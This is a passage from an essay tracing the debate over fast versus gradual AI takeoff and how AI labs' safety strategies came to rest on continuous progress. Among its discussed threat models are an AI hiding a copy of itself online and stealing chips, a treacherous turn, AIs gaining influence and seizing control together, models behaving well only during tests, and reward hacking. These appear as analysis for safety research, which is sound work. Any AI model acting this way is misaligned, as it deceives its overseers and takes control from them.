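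He also expected the first AGI to look more like MuZero, a DeepMind program that learns games without being given the rules, than like GPT-3, because he said MuZero scales with computing power and GPT-3 does not. This is confusing, since GPT-3 was famous for its scale. He probably meant that GPT-3, once trained, could make little use of extra computation, whereas a program that searches can use it to look further ahead. If so, the argument is now much weaker, because later language models do improve when they have more computation to reason before answering.

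### What Yudkowsky gave up

The clearest change concerns self-improvement. In September 2021 Yudkowsky told a group of mostly anonymous researchers that he had been unpleasantly surprised by how little architectural complexity a system needs to begin generalising, and by how quickly such systems improve with more computation. He could now imagine someone scaling a system somewhat beyond human ability without the recursive self-improvement he had once thought necessary. He therefore thought it more plausible that the world would spend some time with AGI that was not yet superintelligent, though he was not sure this would help.

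Yudkowsky was more precise in an exchange with Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds work on AI safety. Tallinn pictured the route to superintelligence as the edge of a pit, and Yudkowsky suggested adding a slide leading down to it. On the slide, AI gets better because developers give it more computation, and Yudkowsky said his theory did not strongly constrain how fast that would happen. At the edge, the AI becomes good enough to improve itself all the way to superintelligence. He was confident only that an AI well above the level of the great mathematician John von Neumann would be over the edge, and he thought a system below the human level might be too.

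This differs considerably from the 2013 account, in which self-improvement drove the whole process. It allows for years of gradual progress, which is much of what Christiano expected, but self-improvement still causes an abrupt takeoff at the end. In one of the scenarios Yudkowsky gave Christiano, a laboratory's AI helps to build its successor, the company gives the successor ten times as much computing time, and the resulting AI hides a copy of itself on the internet and steals more chips. The AI now rebuilds itself by running experiments on stolen chips instead of editing its own source code, though Yudkowsky stressed that this was only one possibility.

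It is harder to show that Yudkowsky gave up the idea of a small team. By 2021 his examples involved large organisations. He described a boardroom deciding to spend $100 million on scaling up a promising system, and he guessed that if AGI arrived in anything like the current world, DeepMind would have it first. But he had already named Google and governments among the possible builders in 2013. MIRI wrote in December 2017 that AGI might come from anything between a small startup and a multinational collaboration, depending on how much money early systems needed. The 2017 strategy update also advised that smaller groups, too, should sometimes keep results private in case they brought AGI closer. Yudkowsky's typical example had become more expensive by 2021, but I would not call that a retraction, because he never treated the small team as essential to his argument.

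He did expect the cost barrier to fall quickly. He thought other laboratories would have AGI within a year or two of DeepMind, and that intelligence agencies and hobbyists would then get it through theft or independent work. This qualifies his earlier expectation that one project would be far ahead. He also thought making the system safe would take longer than a year or two, so that lead would be no use to a careful developer.

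Yudkowsky regarded the whole record as a victory over Hanson, and told the same group in September 2021 that reality had turned out more extreme than his own side of their debate. However, *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later comparison of the incidental predictions both men made during the debate, concludes that Hanson probably did a little better. It also quotes Yudkowsky's definition of "fast" at the time, a timescale of "weeks or hours rather than years or decades". That part of the forecast was still untested in 2021, because nobody had yet built the kind of AI it was about.

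### What he kept

Yudkowsky's main forecast was that the economy would keep growing at about 5% a year until everyone died in the space of a few seconds. He did not accept that AI would transform the economy before it became dangerous, and he did not expect the sudden leap in growth that Christiano attributed to fast takeoff.

Yudkowsky argued that a small difference in technology can make a very large difference in what a system does. Christiano assumed that a slightly worse AI would have a slightly smaller effect on the world. Yudkowsky agreed that there would always be a slightly worse AI, but denied that its effects had to be nearly as large. AlphaGo's methods were only a small advance on earlier AI, yet it broke the trend in Go. He also argued that an AI that could hide 95% of its plans from its operators would wait, while one that could hide all of them would act, so a small gain in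 ability could completely change behaviour. Regulation could also keep useful systems out of the economy. A faster way to design a vaccine, for example, saves little time when most of the delay comes from approval.

These examples show that steady technical progress can have uneven effects, but not that it usually does. In most of them, somebody either crosses a sharp threshold or meets an obstacle outside the technology. Much therefore depends on whether general intelligence has such a threshold. Yudkowsky's main evidence that it does was still the difference between humans and chimpanzees, which he had used in 2013.

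In June 2022 he published *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities*, a list of reasons to expect that AGI will kill everyone. It starts by citing AlphaZero, the successor to AlphaGo Zero, as evidence that AI will not stop at the human level or learn at human speed. He argued that developers must succeed on the "first critical try", because if they fail with an AI powerful enough to kill everyone, nobody will be left to correct the mistake. He thought rapid gains in ability were likely and could break many safety measures at about the same time, exposing problems that had not appeared in weaker systems. He also expected that two years after one group became able to destroy the world, about five others would be able to as well. A later review, *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, presents Soares's 2022 post on a "sharp left turn" as an elaboration of a point in this list.

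The argument about the first critical try does not require a fast takeoff. Even if AI improves gradually for a decade, at some point it will first become able to overpower its developers, who will have tested their methods only on systems that could not. Gradual progress helps if those earlier systems are similar enough to the dangerous one for the lessons to carry over. Yudkowsky expected that they would not, because an AI able to deceive its developers would behave differently from one that is not. This argument is probably the most important part of his earlier view that he kept, since it lets him concede that takeoff may be slower and still expect the same outcome.

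By the time Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025, they had built deep learning into the argument. They say that developers grow modern AIs rather than craft them, and so cannot put goals into them by hand. The book's story of catastrophe begins with a company training a large model and running it on an enormous number of chips, rather than with a brilliant programmer writing a program that rewrites itself. They still argue that developers get only one chance with a system stronger than they are. A critic of the book pointed out that Yudkowsky had reached much the same conclusion in 2006, when he assumed that people would design AIs by hand. If the conclusion was the same under both assumptions, the success of deep learning can't be strong evidence for it, although the danger may not depend on how people build the AI.

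Bostrom's position is harder to follow because he wrote much less about takeoff after 2014. In 2017 he warned in a paper on openness in AI development that sharing source code and scientific results could make the final stage of a race between developers closer and leave less time for safety. His best-known later works are about other subjects. They include a 2019 paper on technologies that could devastate civilization by default and *Deep Utopia* (2024), a book about what people would do in a world where technology had solved their practical problems. None of these works replaces the forecast in *Superintelligence*, and they show little change in his view of takeoff mainly because he wrote little in them about how long it would last.

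## The case for continuity and who adopted it

For a decade Hanson was the best-known opponent of sudden takeoff. He expected the first human-level AIs to be copies of scanned human brains. Deep learning made that look less likely, and *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes the "gradualist torch" as passing to Christiano. Christiano published his case for gradual takeoff on 24 February 2018. On the same day AI Impacts introduced a collection of the arguments for a sudden jump. In *Will AI see sudden progress?*, Katja Grace (2018) found the debate disappointing because it had changed so few minds.

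### A slightly worse version, slightly earlier

Christiano's argument rests on two claims. The first is the familiar one that a slightly worse version is easier to build and so comes earlier. The second is that an AI slightly worse than an incredibly intelligent one would add almost as much to economic growth and military power. If both claims are true, the most powerful AI arrives in a world that weaker AI has already transformed. Christiano thought this pattern had held up very well in the history of technology, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception.

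Christiano expected investors to fill the gaps between one AI system and the next. Suppose a company is about to spend $10 billion (an invented figure) on training an AI that could take over the world. He reasoned that six months earlier, it would almost certainly have been worthwhile for someone to spend half as much on an AI that could transform the world but not take it over, because they could have collected six months of enormous profits.

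Christiano applied the same reasoning to self-improvement, arguing that an AI that is mediocre at improving itself will come before one that is great at it. In their exchange, Yudkowsky objected that feedback loops do not behave like this, and returned to the neutron factor *k* from his 2013 text. A small difference in *k* has a large effect over many generations. If a pile starts with a thousand neutrons, after 10,000 generations it has practically none left with a *k* of 0.999, but about 22 million with a *k* of 1.001. Yudkowsky wrote that the mediocre self-improver might therefore come only a month or an hour before the great one.

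The reactor comparison fits less well while people still do most of the research. In the earlier example of Bostrom's crossover, the AI does a tenth of the design work at first, so doubling its contribution speeds up progress by only about a tenth. Research can therefore accelerate smoothly as AI takes over more of it. Progress would jump only if the AI's contribution grew very suddenly, which could happen if an important ability arrived all at once.

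### Abilities that do nothing until they are complete

This possibility is the main objection to Christiano's second claim. In 2020, Sammy Martin used three technologies to explain the dispute. Early guns were worse than crossbows in some ways and better in others, and each later design improved on the last. Powered flight came more suddenly, partly because few people were working on it and partly because there are few intermediate steps between a glider and an aeroplane. Nuclear weapons are the purest case of sudden progress, since a chain reaction does not happen at all until many breakthroughs come together, however much a government spends. Yudkowsky made a similar point about the Wright brothers, whose earlier prototypes were not just slightly slower versions of the Flyer.

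In AI, the ability most likely to work like this is general intelligence. Christiano discussed a "universality threshold", beyond which a system can keep learning by itself until it reaches arbitrarily high ability. He thought that if universality helped a great deal, designers would accept a slower or more expensive system to get it, because they want their systems to be useful. The first universal AIs would then be rather weak, and would appear well before AI transformed the world. He suspected that researchers could already build universal AIs, but did not bother because the results would be extremely slow. He therefore rejected the picture of early AI as a person with a slowly shrinking handicap, who crosses the threshold late, when already good at most things, and whose ability then shoots up.

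Yudkowsky thought it very plausible that the first general AI would be a weaker thinker than a human, but he denied that this guaranteed several years of gradual change afterwards. He argued that a company with an exciting prototype could give it 100 times as much computation, and that the prototype might also have abilities no early human had, such as writing code.

The objection is a good one, because Christiano's answer gives the order of events but not the time between them. As with Bostrom's hardware overhang, that time depends partly on how much more computation developers can afford.

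Rob Bensinger of MIRI compared the two sides to people in the early twentieth century guessing at the power of a nuclear bomb before they understood the physics, with one side imagining a better kind of TNT and the other a small sun. He called this an unfair caricature, but it explains why the argument was so hard to settle. Martin tried to make the disagreement more concrete by using the computer scientist Stuart Russell's list of abilities that AI still lacked. Suppose an AI understands language, builds on what it has learned and finds new kinds of action to take, but is poor at managing its own thinking. By Martin's account, Christiano would expect it to be fairly capable anyway, while MIRI would expect it to be far less capable than an AI with all four abilities.

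### How the view spread

Christiano had already urged researchers to work on prosaic alignment, which assumes that developers will build powerful AI with methods much like today's. A continuous takeoff suits that work because it gives researchers weaker systems of the same kind to practise on. His 2018 case also had support from AI Impacts. It found no argument strong enough to raise the chance of a large jump above the very low rate for technology in general, though it called the question open.

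Some of the early doubts about sudden takeoff came from inside Bostrom's institute. In 2018 Ben Garfinkel, a researcher there, gave a talk called "How sure are we about this AI stuff?" at a conference on effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. He later explained his doubts at length on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, which advises people in that movement on their careers (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris 2020, *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*).

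Garfinkel contrasted two pictures of how advanced AI might arrive. In the "brain in a box" picture, a single system of roughly human ability appears in a world that otherwise looks much like ours. In the other, AI takes over a few more human tasks each year, while individual systems gradually become more general, plan further ahead and need less supervision. The first system that can do everything a person can do might then already be far better than people at most things, and many other systems would be superhuman in their own fields. On this view, "human-level AI" is a poor starting point for a takeoff, because no system is ever at human level on all tasks at once.

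He also concluded that if AI advances gradually, people should see minor versions of safety problems before catastrophic ones. He did not think this would solve everything. Governments have handled climate change badly even though it is gradual, but they would have handled it worse if the climate had changed completely overnight.

Eric Drexler, also at the institute, made the gradual picture more specific in his 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence*. He described advanced AI as a large collection of services, each doing a bounded job such as translating a text or designing a part. Developing new AI is itself a set of such jobs, so AI can speed up AI research without any one system rewriting itself. Drexler's account allows for very fast progress and mainly leaves out the single general agent that becomes far more capable than every other system.

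Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher whose *Alignment Newsletter* summarised new work for the field, also took up the question. In a 2020 draft newsletter entry on Martin's essay, Shah agreed that the two camps differed mainly over the path to powerful AI, but called the path a pretty important question.

By August 2019 the gradual view had a standard form. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) reported hearing it several times. According to this view, growth would be continuous and spread among many projects, as in the Industrial Revolution, and no project would dominate because others would always be only slightly weaker. Its supporters often cited Christiano. The philosopher Will MacAskill, a founder of effective altruism, said on the same 80,000 Hours podcast that many of the most prominent people no longer pushed Bostrom's arguments, though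 he had no idea how common each argument was.

These texts show that views changed among people who read and cited one another, several of them in Oxford. They do not show what share of safety researchers agreed, and later interviews are better evidence on that. Some people still defended the idea of sudden takeoff by a small team, and *Foom & Doom 1* argued for it at length years later.

### How much of Bostrom's argument needs a jump

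If AI is likely to improve continuously, do the older reasons for worrying about it still hold? In *A shift in arguments for AI risk*, which came from work he had done at Bostrom's institute, Tom Adamczewski (2019) found three places where *Superintelligence* relies on a discontinuity.

A single AI can gain a decisive strategic advantage only if it is far more powerful than every other AI, and it is hard to see how that could happen without a sudden jump in capability. Developers cannot solve alignment by trial and error if the first powerful system appears suddenly, but they may be able to if weaker systems fail first. Bostrom also warned of a "treacherous turn", in which an AI behaves well while it is weak and turns on people once it is strong enough to win. If AI improves gradually, some earlier AI will probably turn on people before it is strong enough to win, or get caught trying to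 deceive its developers.

Adamczewski thought the alignment problem remained even without a sudden jump in AI capabilities. Christiano and Grace still expected that if AIs with the wrong goals ran most of the economy, human values would gradually lose their influence over the future. Neither seemed to have decided whether this would count as an existential risk, a threat to humanity's survival or long-term future. Other writers worried that people would misuse AI, that it would make war between great powers more likely, or that competition would erode what people value. These harms could also occur without a jump, but Adamczewski thought they would rarely be existential in scale. Nobody had worked out the newer arguments in as much detail as Bostrom's.

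According to a draft entry for Shah's newsletter, posted under Adamczewski's summary, the important gap in a gradual takeoff is between AIs and people, rather than between the strongest AI and the next strongest, as in Bostrom's scenario. The entry also included an obvious objection to the gradual scenario, that people might simply fix the AIs while they are still weak, and gave two reasons why this might not happen. An obvious flaw can still be hard to repair, and owners may keep using a flawed AI if it works well enough.

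Martin thought such accounts overstated the change. He was responding mainly to MacAskill, who had suggested that the new arguments shared little with the old ones except their conclusion. Martin replied that the old argument sets a limit that both sides accept. An AI better than people at everything could improve AI very quickly, and progress is now much slower than that, so it has to speed up somewhere in between. He added a line to a graph from *Superintelligence* to show the difference. Bostrom's curve bends sharply when AI reaches human level, and again at the crossover. Martin's curve steepens all the way and ends up about as steep, but sooner, because the acceleration starts earlier. On this account, people had become less confident in a sharp bend, but most of their other beliefs had stayed the same.

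This accurately describes what Christiano expected. He had said in an interview that safety researchers roughly agreed that progress would already have exploded by the time anyone built human-level AI. But Adamczewski's account better describes the case for worrying about AI. The sharp bend had supported three important steps in Bostrom's argument, so anyone who stopped expecting it needed another reason to expect a catastrophe. Martin pointed out that both sides still thought a superhuman AI would improve itself explosively if someone introduced it into a world with no other AI. But gradualists do not expect superhuman AI to arrive in such a world. Garfinkel and Drexler had also changed more than their probability estimates, since both doubted that forecasts should focus on a single general system.

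Neither account allows enough for people who had never been sure there would be a discontinuity. One commenter on Adamczewski's summary thought that many who worried about one had always considered it less than 50% likely, and prepared for it because so much was at stake. Someone in this group who went from 40% to 20% would give Bostrom's argument half as much weight, even though they had never thought a discontinuity was the most likely outcome.

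### Gradual and still dangerous

Garfinkel hoped that people would notice problems early and deal with them. A later critic of Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, quoted in *What the discontinuity is, if not FOOM?*, added that the AIs themselves could help. People would align a fairly weak AI, work with it to align a stronger one, and continue step by step. This is probably the best reason to think that continuity makes AI safer, but each AI has to be trustworthy enough to help align the next.

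For a slower takeoff to be safer, people also have to respond sensibly to what they see. Christiano had written that powerful AI would arrive when everyone was probably already "freaking out". Yudkowsky answered with the example of Covid, which came in fairly predictable waves. It alarmed governments, but in his view they never seriously considered many of the most useful measures, such as building more vaccine factories. Another commenter on Adamczewski's summary was confident that a takeoff lasting 200 years would be slow enough, but not that a shorter one would be. In a shorter one, countries might spend decades arguing about worse and worse accidents, with some banning the research and others speeding it up.

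Christiano did not think gradual progress was safe either. His *What failure looks like*, from March 2019, describes two ways of losing control, in place of the usual image of a malicious AI that surprises its creators and quickly overpowers everyone.

In the first scenario, machine learning makes people much better at getting whatever they can measure. It is easier to train an AI to reduce the number of reported crimes than to reduce crime, and a capable AI might lower the number by discouraging people from reporting. As more of the world runs on such systems, measured results keep improving while people lose the ability to see what is going wrong or to change it. In the second scenario, training produces some AIs that try to gain influence, because gaining influence helped them do well in training. They behave well as long as doing so benefits them. Then, perhaps during a war or some other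 crisis, many of them fail at once and people cannot recover control. This failure is sudden even though AI had improved gradually, and it does not require any single system to be far ahead of the rest.

In a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan on the podcast AXRP, Christiano explained why people might be unable to go back. He imagined them delegating the world's work to 100 billion AI "employees". By then people would have no other way to do the work, and the AIs together would be powerful enough to stop anyone who tried to remove them.

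In his 2019 post, Kokotajlo accepted a takeoff like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster, and defended the more traditional worry that one project could still come to dominate. He thought that since the Industrial Revolution, a country with technology 30 years ahead of its rivals could probably have conquered them. At 10 to 100 times the speed, a lead of about four months to three years might be enough, and leads of that length are fairly common. One commenter was less sure about the history, and pointed out that the United States had roughly a 30-year lead in weapons when it invaded Afghanistan and still suffered a political defeat.

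Christiano doubted that a company could keep such a lead. Secrecy would cost it income, as Hanson had argued, and in an economy growing that fast its rivals could soon buy far more computation. Kokotajlo answered that investors or a rich parent company might support a secretive project for a few years, or a government might tax everyone else to pay for one. Christiano agreed that a major world power might pull far enough ahead to win a war easily.

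Kokotajlo himself later found a different mistake, which he explained in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (decisive strategic advantage). He had confused a lead in time with a lead in ideas. In an invented example, a project's rivals find ten ideas a year, so a three-year lead consists of 30 secret ideas and a 30-year lead of 300. If everyone then innovates ten times faster, a three-year lead may be enough to dominate, but it takes 300 ideas, and a project with only its original 30 is less than four months ahead. The project can add to its secrets only through its own discoveries, because its rivals benefit just as much from public research. If it makes only a small share of the world's discoveries, keeping a three-year lead is almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a 30-year one would have been in the twentieth century.

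He concluded that his original argument was wrong, and that a takeoff spread over many projects makes it harder for any of them to dominate. He still thought one company could probably dominate if it was doing something like 30% of the important research when takeoff began. He also thought a company would not need to fight its government if it could use AI-assisted lobbying and activism to gain control of it. But by then the catastrophe he found most plausible was a version of Christiano's second story, in which powerful AIs join forces and take control from humans.

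## The continuity premise in laboratory safety strategies

The safety teams at AI companies had to decide what to study while their systems were still weak, and most chose the machine-learning methods then in use. Christiano had made the fullest argument for this choice in November 2016, more than a year before he published his case for gradual takeoff.

In his essay on prosaic alignment, Christiano started from the possibility, which he put above 10%, that someone would build AGI without learning anything fundamentally new about how intelligence works. He thought developers would probably use reinforcement learning, in which training strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high score. He illustrated the danger with an automated company that learns to maximise its profits. Its shareholders do well as long as they control its hardware and the law can restrain it. But if the company becomes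 much more powerful than its shareholders, they have no way to make it act for them. Developers could train a system to increase a number such as profit, but they did not know how to train one to carry out people's wishes.

Christiano thought this case should probably be the largest focus of alignment research, even though it might never arise. Researchers could start immediately, because existing proposals depended little on unknown details such as the network's design. Even if those details mattered, guessing them would waste only a limited amount of work. If the most likely design had a one in four chance of being right, researchers who knew the right design would be at most four times as efficient as those who bet on the most likely one.

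He also gave extra weight to the possibility that powerful AI would come soon, because he guessed that an hour of alignment work mattered about ten times as much if AI arrived within 15 years. AI that arrives soon is more likely to use familiar methods, so this weighting also favors prosaic AGI. As an invented example, if AI has a 20% chance of arriving soon, and existing methods would be enough to build it in half of those cases but in only a tenth of the others, the chance of prosaic AGI is 18%. Counting the early cases ten times as much raises its weighted share to 39%.

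Some researchers, especially at MIRI, thought nobody could align such an AI without understanding intelligence much more deeply. Christiano replied that they had no rigorous argument for this, and that finding one would be valuable because it would show that developers had to coordinate to avoid a catastrophe.

None of this requires a continuous takeoff, since a company could use familiar methods to train a network a thousand times larger than its last one. In 2016, Christiano did not expect experience with AI to solve the problem. He thought having the finished system might make researchers several times more efficient, but wouldn't tell them how to proceed if they had no idea. So, like MIRI, he wanted researchers to find a workable approach in advance.

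### Testing, repairing and moving up

The laboratories came to rely on a more hopeful argument, in which researchers solve alignment as AI improves. The process has four steps:

1. Researchers apply an alignment method to today's model and look for failures.
2. They change the method until those failures go away.
3. They apply the repaired method to a slightly stronger model.
4. If that model behaves well, it helps them supervise the next one, and they start again.

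OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a case in which a few staff were using a model built for long tasks and it failed in ways that the company's tests had not caught. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, improved the model's alignment and added monitoring of whole runs. It then restored limited access.

If the next model were a large jump ahead of today's, researchers could still find and repair the faults of today's model, but the repaired method might not work on the next one. The next model might have abilities its predecessor lacked, such as recognising a test and behaving well only while the test lasts, and the repair would not cover the faults that resulted. Researchers would also lose today's model as a useful assistant for checking the next one. A model can probably check the work of one slightly stronger than itself,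 since checking is often easier than doing, but it may not be able to follow the work of a much stronger one at all.

It is less obvious that many small steps are safer than one large one, because that depends on how risk grows with the size of the step. In an invented example, a model ten units stronger than its predecessor has a 50% chance of defeating the safety method that worked before. If risk grows with the square of the step, a one-unit step has a risk of 0.5%, and ten in a row have a combined risk of about 5%. But if risk grows in proportion to the step, each one-unit step has a risk of 5%, and ten have a combined risk of about 40%, not much lower than the 50% risk of the single large step.

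Supporters of continuity mostly rely on catching a failure before taking the next step. For example, researchers could regularly give a model opportunities to deceive them, and stop to study its first clumsy attempts. Those attempts would also give them convincing examples to show others.

Repairs also take time. If a repair takes two months and a stronger model arrives every week, about eight new models will appear before researchers finish. Small steps are then not enough, and developers have to pause between them or use AI to speed up the repairs.

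### What the early papers assumed

The first laboratory papers on alignment contain almost nothing about takeoff. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016), which Christiano co-wrote with colleagues at Google, OpenAI and Stanford, listed five problems that researchers could study in existing systems. Its main example was a cleaning robot that, if rewarded for seeing no mess, might cover the mess up instead of cleaning it. The paper predicted that such problems would matter more as AI became more capable, which at most implies continuity.

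In the same year, Taylor and colleagues at MIRI (2016) set a stricter standard. They also studied machine learning, but wanted methods that would work on systems much more capable than any that existed. They considered a method unsatisfactory if it depended on an AI not discovering some fact or not thinking of some strategy. Work that meets this standard is useful even if capabilities jump, though it is harder to test.

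In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, including Christiano, Amodei and Jan Leike, published a way to train a system from human judgments. People watched pairs of short clips of the system's behaviour and chose the one closer to what they wanted. A second network, called the reward model, learned to give each clip a score *r* that fitted their choices:

P(people prefer A to B) = e^*r*(A) / (e^*r*(A) + e^*r*(B))

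If clip A scores two points more than clip B, for instance, people should prefer clip A about 88% of the time. The system then learned to earn high scores. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 human judgments, which people gave in less than an hour.

This paper does not discuss continuity, but one of its experiments shows why it might matter. When the researchers collected all the human judgments at the start, a system playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to very long rallies. The reward model's scores were reliable only for behaviour similar to what people had already seen. Collecting judgments throughout training let people correct the reward model as the system changed.

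People cannot judge work that they don't understand, and three proposals from 2018 tried to get around this. In amplification, which Christiano and colleagues tested at OpenAI, a person splits a hard question into parts and gives them to copies of the current model. The model then learns to produce the combined answer by itself, which prepares it to help with harder questions. The experiments used puzzles about algorithms, with a simple program in place of the person. One puzzle asked where an item ends up after many repeats of the same shuffle, which can be answered by asking two questions, each about half as many repeats.

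Leike and colleagues at DeepMind proposed recursive reward modelling, in which AI helps people judge other AI. Someone who wants a system to write a fantasy novel could first train simpler systems to summarise the plot or check the prose. The proposal assumes that judging a result is usually easier than producing it.

Amplification and reward modelling both imply continuity, because each model has to be good enough to help train or judge the next. However, the steps from one model to the next occur within a training scheme, and developers have some control over their size. The rest of the world could still see an abrupt change when the company releases the result.

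Debate, a third proposal, depends much less on continuity. Two AIs argue for different answers and a person decides which argument is better. In a test by Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Amodei at OpenAI, the judge was a program that had to identify a handwritten digit from six pixels. It was right 59% of the time when the pixels were random and 89% when two debaters, one of them honest, chose them. Debate might still work after a large jump in capability if both debaters improve together, since each can still expose the other's mistakes. It fails if a debater becomes able to convince people of a false answer that its opponent cannot refute in terms they understand.

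### When OpenAI changed its mind

OpenAI's Charter, published in April 2018, does not include the continuity premise. OpenAI worried that the last stage of AGI development could become a race without time for precautions. It promised to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project that came close to AGI first. A typical condition would be that the project had a better-than-even chance of success within two years. This promise makes most sense if AGI is a recognisable goal that one project reaches before the others. It does not imply a jump, though, because developers could approach that goal gradually.

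In *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025), OpenAI confirmed that it had once thought of AGI as a discontinuous moment, but now considered the first AGI one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. As an example of its earlier approach, it cited its initial decision to withhold the full version of GPT-2, a language model from February 2019, over fears of misuse. OpenAI wrote that if AGI arrives discontinuously, developers can only practise for it by treating today's systems with more caution than they seem to need, whereas if progress is continuous, they learn how to make the next system safe by using the current one, which it called iterative deployment.

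Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, had worked on the release of GPT-2 and accused the company of rewriting its history (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI released four versions of GPT-2 between February and November 2019, each larger than the last, and Brundage regarded this as an early case of iterative deployment. The release record supports him on GPT-2, but it doesn't settle what OpenAI's leaders expected from AGI at the time, since a company could release models in stages and still think of AGI as a single moment. The 2025 post is therefore good evidence that OpenAI had adopted the premise, but poor evidence of when it did so.

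OpenAI's account of its change of mind also left the meaning of "continuous" unclear. The first complaint in MIRI's *A response to OpenAI’s “How we think about safety and alignment”* is that the company's message about the pace of AGI development is confusing. MIRI asks what "continuous" is supposed to mean and calls the assumptions behind OpenAI's plan unproven.

The company had stated the premise earlier and more carefully in *Our approach to alignment research*, from August 2022. It planned to train AI with human feedback, then train AI to help people evaluate other AI, and finally train AI to do alignment research. It had some results for the first two steps. People preferred the answers of InstructGPT, a language model trained with human feedback, to those of a model about 100 times its size. People evaluating summaries found about 50% more flaws when they were shown criticisms written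 by an AI.

In 2022, OpenAI expected the change from current systems to AGI to be somewhat continuous, and its plan depended on this. It warned that most lessons from InstructGPT might not be directly useful if there were major jumps or changes in method. It also acknowledged that the plan gave too little weight to interpretability research, which tries to find out what is happening inside a network. That research would be especially valuable if a model's earlier behaviour stopped being a good guide to its later behaviour.

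Anthropic, the company Amodei had co-founded in 2021, took a similar approach in its first alignment papers, though they imply continuity rather than state it. "A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment", published by Amanda Askell and colleagues in December 2021, compared ways of making models of up to 52 billion parameters helpful, honest and harmless. In April 2022 Yuntao Bai and colleagues reported training an assistant with feedback that they updated about once a week. The training made small models worse at other tasks but larger ones slightly better. Anthropic could reasonably hope that this trend would continue, though it is a more useful guide if the next model resembles the last.

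Anthropic also published a reason to doubt the continuity premise. In February 2022, Deep Ganguli and colleagues gave examples of abilities that appear abruptly even though prediction error falls smoothly. Versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters got less than 1% of three-digit additions right. The version with 13 billion got 8% right, and the one with 175 billion got 80%. Developers who tested only the smaller models would have had little reason to expect the largest model's score. However, the models differed greatly in size, so these figures do not show that accuracy would also have jumped if each model had been only slightly larger than the last.

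### Continuity as a reason to go faster

OpenAI's premise later became part of a case for building AGI sooner. In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that many people at the company thought short timelines and a slow takeoff would be safest. He expected shorter timelines to make coordination easier and leave less spare computing power for a sudden leap, and a slower takeoff to give researchers time to learn by experiment how to make AI safe.

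*Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* argues that it can make sense to reach powerful AI earlier if the takeoff then lasts longer, because a month of research on a very powerful AI may be worth more than a month of research today. Continuity also makes AI assistance seem safer, because each assistant would be only slightly more capable than one that had already proved harmless.

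A commenter objected that companies can speed up AI but cannot choose a slow takeoff, because takeoff speed depends mostly on the technology. He made rough guesses about the chance of survival in two possible worlds. If takeoff is fast and alignment is hard, speeding up lowers the chance from 1% to 0%. If spare computing power matters a great deal and alignment is only tricky, speeding up raises it from 5% to 50%. If the two worlds are equally likely, the average chance is 25% with speeding up and 3% without, so he preferred to speed up. Almost all of that difference comes from the 50% he assumed, and a laboratory would need good evidence for such a figure before acting on it.

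### The sharp left turn

The objection that bears most directly on this work is the "sharp left turn", which Soares published in mid-2022. He argued that at some point an AI's abilities would start to generalise far beyond its training, as human abilities went far beyond what evolution had selected for, but that its good behaviour would not. Alignment methods that had worked until then would fail, possibly all at once.

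Soares thought an AI's abilities would improve without its alignment keeping up, because experience corrects bad reasoning but not wrong goals. An AI that reasons badly about bridges will build bridges that fall down, so it has a reason to reason better, and the better habits of reasoning also help it in other fields. Nothing similar pushes it towards the goals its developers intended, because an AI can have perfectly accurate beliefs about physics and still have the wrong goals.

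If this is right, the third step of test-and-repair fails even if the researchers did everything well. They would have removed all the failures they could find in weaker models, but those models never had the abilities that mattered. More testing before the turn would not help much unless researchers learned from it something about how the system would behave afterward.

In August 2022, Victoria Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind responded by separating Soares's argument into claims. It depends on the claims that abilities will generalise to many domains, that earlier alignment methods will fail when this happens, and that people will not be able to intervene. The researchers treated two other claims as optional: that the abilities all generalise at the same time, and that they do so abruptly. This makes the objection harder to dismiss, because even if progress is continuous, a method could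 fail gradually while developers mistake the early signs for minor faults.

In November the same group considered how developers might get through such a transition. Developers would try to find a model that already had the right goals and understood its own situation before its abilities began to generalise. Such a model would want to keep its goals and could help preserve them as it changed. This reverses part of Soares's argument, because the AI's growing ability would help alignment. But developers would have to know that the model had the right goals, and a model that was only pretending to have them might look the same.

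Leike, who had moved to OpenAI, gave a reason to hope that developers could find such a model. He had earlier pictured AGI coming from agents that learned to win games from scratch, whose developers would have had to teach them both what people value and to care about it. Language models learn a great deal about human values from text, and he thought their objectives were fairly easy to change. That makes alignment easier than it looked when Soares and Yudkowsky first developed their arguments. Soares, however, expected a capable AI to understand what people want, so Leike's point does not refute him. They disagree about whether training can make an AI act on that understanding in situations very different from its training.

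### Belief, or the only work available

The laboratories may have studied existing models because they believed in continuity, or because they had nothing else to experiment on. The early papers support the second, simpler explanation. They hardly mention takeoff, and Christiano's case for prosaic alignment did not depend on a particular view of it. Machine-learning researchers also expect one another to produce measurable results, which was hard to do by theorising about an AI that did not exist. OpenAI's warning in 2022 fits this explanation too. Someone who thought a jump was fairly likely could still work on InstructGPT, reasoning that the work would help if no jump came and that nobody had a better plan if one did.

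Convenience explains much less of what the companies planned to do with the results. OpenAI's strategy depended on today's AI helping to align its successors, which a team that only wanted something to test had no need to expect. Convenience alone also does not explain why OpenAI came to regard releasing models as a safety measure. Some of the people involved certainly believed in continuity by then, as Christiano's public arguments show. The poll that DeepMind's alignment team took of its own members in 2022 is more direct evidence of what people believed than any strategy document.

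There is also a commercial explanation, since iterative deployment lets a company sell its models. Brundage worried that OpenAI's 2025 post would shift the burden of proof, so that a model would be released unless there was overwhelming evidence of immediate danger. A company could sincerely believe the premise and also benefit from it, and the documents cannot show how much each motive counted. They do show that the research came before the explicit premise.

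### From continuous progress to safety cases

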